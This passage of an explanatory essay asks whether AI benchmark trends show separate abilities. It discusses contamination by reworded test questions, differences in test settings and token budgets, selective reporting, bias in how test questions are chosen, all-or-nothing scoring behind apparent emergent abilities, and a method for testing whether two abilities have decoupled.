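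To measure the effect, the researchers wrote new versions of questions from MuSR, the benchmark of reasoning about long stories, and mixed them into training data at a realistic rate of about 4 in 10,000. Scores rose by 10 to 11 points on MuSR questions that had no counterpart in the training data. A common check for leaks compares scores on questions the model has seen with scores on ones it hasn't, so it would miss much of the effect.

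The experiment shows that reworded questions can inflate a score, but it doesn't show that Olmo's MuSR score is inflated, because the search had found no MuSR-like problems in Olmo's actual data. In related experiments, scores on a second mystery-solving benchmark stayed flat. This isn't a clear example of false decoupling, because Olmo scored close to guessing on that benchmark, which may have been too hard to show an improvement.

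Developers can search their own training data for test questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for exact matches, near-duplicates and similar meanings. Outsiders can't do this for closed models. Their best option is to wait until the model's training has ended, then write new questions that test the same skill. If the model's lead disappears on the new questions, the original benchmark exaggerated it.

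Even a thorough search for duplicates won't detect training on the test task. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) presents a method that ranks web documents by their similarity to benchmark questions, so developers can pretrain on the closest ones. The top-ranked documents are still only moderately similar to the questions. A model trained on them is better prepared for those benchmarks without having seen anything a duplicate filter should remove.

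### Tools, effort and answer formats

Different test settings can create a gap as large as several generations of progress. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on the harness, and in AISI's experiments a larger token budget helped far more with hacking than with medical questions. If a company raises the default budget between two releases, hacking scores will rise more than medical scores even if the model is unchanged. The limits on WeirdML V2 may instead have hidden a speed-up.

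Combining published scores is particularly risky. Wang and Heckel took the unadjusted scores in their main comparison from other researchers' papers but measured the adjusted scores themselves. Part of the 27-point gap may therefore have disappeared because prompts and answer-length limits became the same for every model.

A model can also score very low because of the format alone. One version of Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.6% on MATH500, compared with 50% for a version with further RL. After Wang and Heckel prepared both versions with one solved problem and a set of questions without answers, the scores were 40.5% and 46.3%. A model can't learn that much maths from so little material, so most of the original 49-point gap probably didn't reflect a difference in maths ability.

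Researchers can check this by running every model on both tests with the same tools, at several budgets. If the size or direction of the gap between two abilities depends on the budget, any claim about their relative progress has to specify the budget.

### Which scores get published and which tests get built

Developers choose which results to publish. Suppose a new model is equally good at the skills tested by ten benchmarks, and its scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest score will be about 3 points above the average, so an announcement that features it will seem to report a special strength. If a different benchmark has the highest score at the next launch, readers may mistake this chance variation for a shift in focus.

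Companies also stop publishing scores on some benchmarks. Lee observes that they no longer report MMLU, presumably because the scores have stopped improving. Published general-knowledge scores then end on a plateau while newer tests show steep gains. Ho and colleagues found only a small difference between reported and unreported benchmarks, so selective reporting may not distort general indices much. To test a claim about two particular abilities, an independent tester should choose the benchmarks before seeing any scores and publish every result.

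The way designers choose a benchmark's questions can also distort trends. They want questions that current models fail, so that there is room to measure improvement. Suppose today's best model has about a 50% chance of answering each of 1,000 candidate questions correctly, and the designer keeps only the 500 or so it gets wrong. The model's score on the new benchmark is 0%, but if it took the test again, it would score about 50% without having improved. Real selection is less extreme, but it can still account for part of the first gains on a new benchmark.

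The same selection makes a new benchmark look like evidence of a missing ability. If researchers look through a hundred kinds of task and build a test around the one where models do worst, its low score shows only that such a task exists, not that the weakness will last or that models have a separate ability for it. To check for a rebound, designers can rerun the models they used for filtering and test models that played no part in it. The second group's scores give a fairer starting point for the trend.

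### All-or-nothing scoring and sudden abilities

In 2022, researchers reported that some abilities were absent in small models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. If that were generally true, abilities would appear at separate and unpredictable times. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers.

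For example, a model that gets each digit of a ten-digit sum right 70% of the time will get the whole answer right about 3% of the time, if errors are independent. That rises to about 11% at 80% accuracy per digit, 35% at 90%, and 60% at 95%. Quanta Magazine reported that when the researchers gave credit for partly correct sequences of digits, progress looked gradual. Scoring only fully correct answers can therefore make two tests of the same skill seem to follow separate trends, because accuracy on one-digit answers improves steadily while accuracy on ten-digit answers stays near zero before rising quickly.

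Later studies found that the scoring method explains some jumps but not all. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues still saw a sharp rise on MMLU when they used the Brier score, which gives partial credit for the probability a model assigns to each answer. Training on the task reduced the jump more. With 64,000 practice examples, older models began to beat guessing at about 6 × 10^20 FLOP instead of 10^22. A straight line against the logarithm of compute then explained 95% of the variance in their scores, up from 63%. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) also reports that training on a task makes the ability visible in weaker models.

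In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), separate training runs of small models learning to add ended in two clusters, one good and one bad, even by a continuous measure based on the worst-predicted token in each answer. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes by continuous measures. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases, but that it is still unclear which jumps reflect real changes inside a model. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) proposes settling this by looking for an internal mechanism, but notes that researchers haven't looked for one for most of the 137 abilities on the best-known list.

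Even a real jump doesn't require a separate cause. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compares models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters at many points in training. On most tasks, their scores followed one curve when plotted against pretraining loss, but different curves when plotted against compute. If every model acquires an ability at the same loss, a shared factor determines when the jump happens. If similarly prepared models made the jump at very different losses, that would be better evidence of separate abilities.

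To check whether a jump is real, *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends using a continuous score, comparing questions of similar difficulty, varying the prompts and removing worked examples from them. It also suggests looking inside the model for signs of progress before the visible jump.

### What would justify a claim of decoupling

A convincing test would start with a prediction from a single factor. Raw trends are a poor substitute. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, Hardy and colleagues found that the rate at which raw scores rose with model size varied across benchmarks, contributors and types of model, and that this variation was almost as large as the average rate. So two raw trend lines will often differ for reasons unrelated to separate abilities.

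Researchers could use older models to estimate each test's difficulty and slope, then hold those values fixed. They could then estimate a new model's general ability from other tests and use it to predict the model's score on the test being checked. Refitting the slopes with the new models included would hide part of the gap between predicted and actual scores.

Suppose a coding test has a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 1, and a new model's other scores imply an ability of 3. The model should get 73% on the coding test. If it gets 56% on 200 questions, the shortfall is 17 points, with a standard error of about 3.5 points. That is too large to be explained by which questions happened to be on the test, but it could still come from an awkward answer format or an error in the estimated slope.

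The case for separate trends is much stronger if several new models, all tested with the same tools and budgets, fall short of the curve on coding but not elsewhere. The tests must leave room for improvement, and older models must have scored well enough on them for the curve to be fitted reliably. If these conditions hold and the shortfall reappears on coding questions written afterwards, preferably in a different format, a single factor would be a poor explanation.

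Researchers could identify the kind of gap by giving all the models the same brief training in coding and testing them again. If the gap closes, developers had neglected to prepare the new models for the task and could fix this with a little training. If it stays open, the models probably differ in something that takes more than practice to acquire. Outsiders can't run this test on many of the leading models because some commercial providers, as Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt point out, make fine-tuning difficult.
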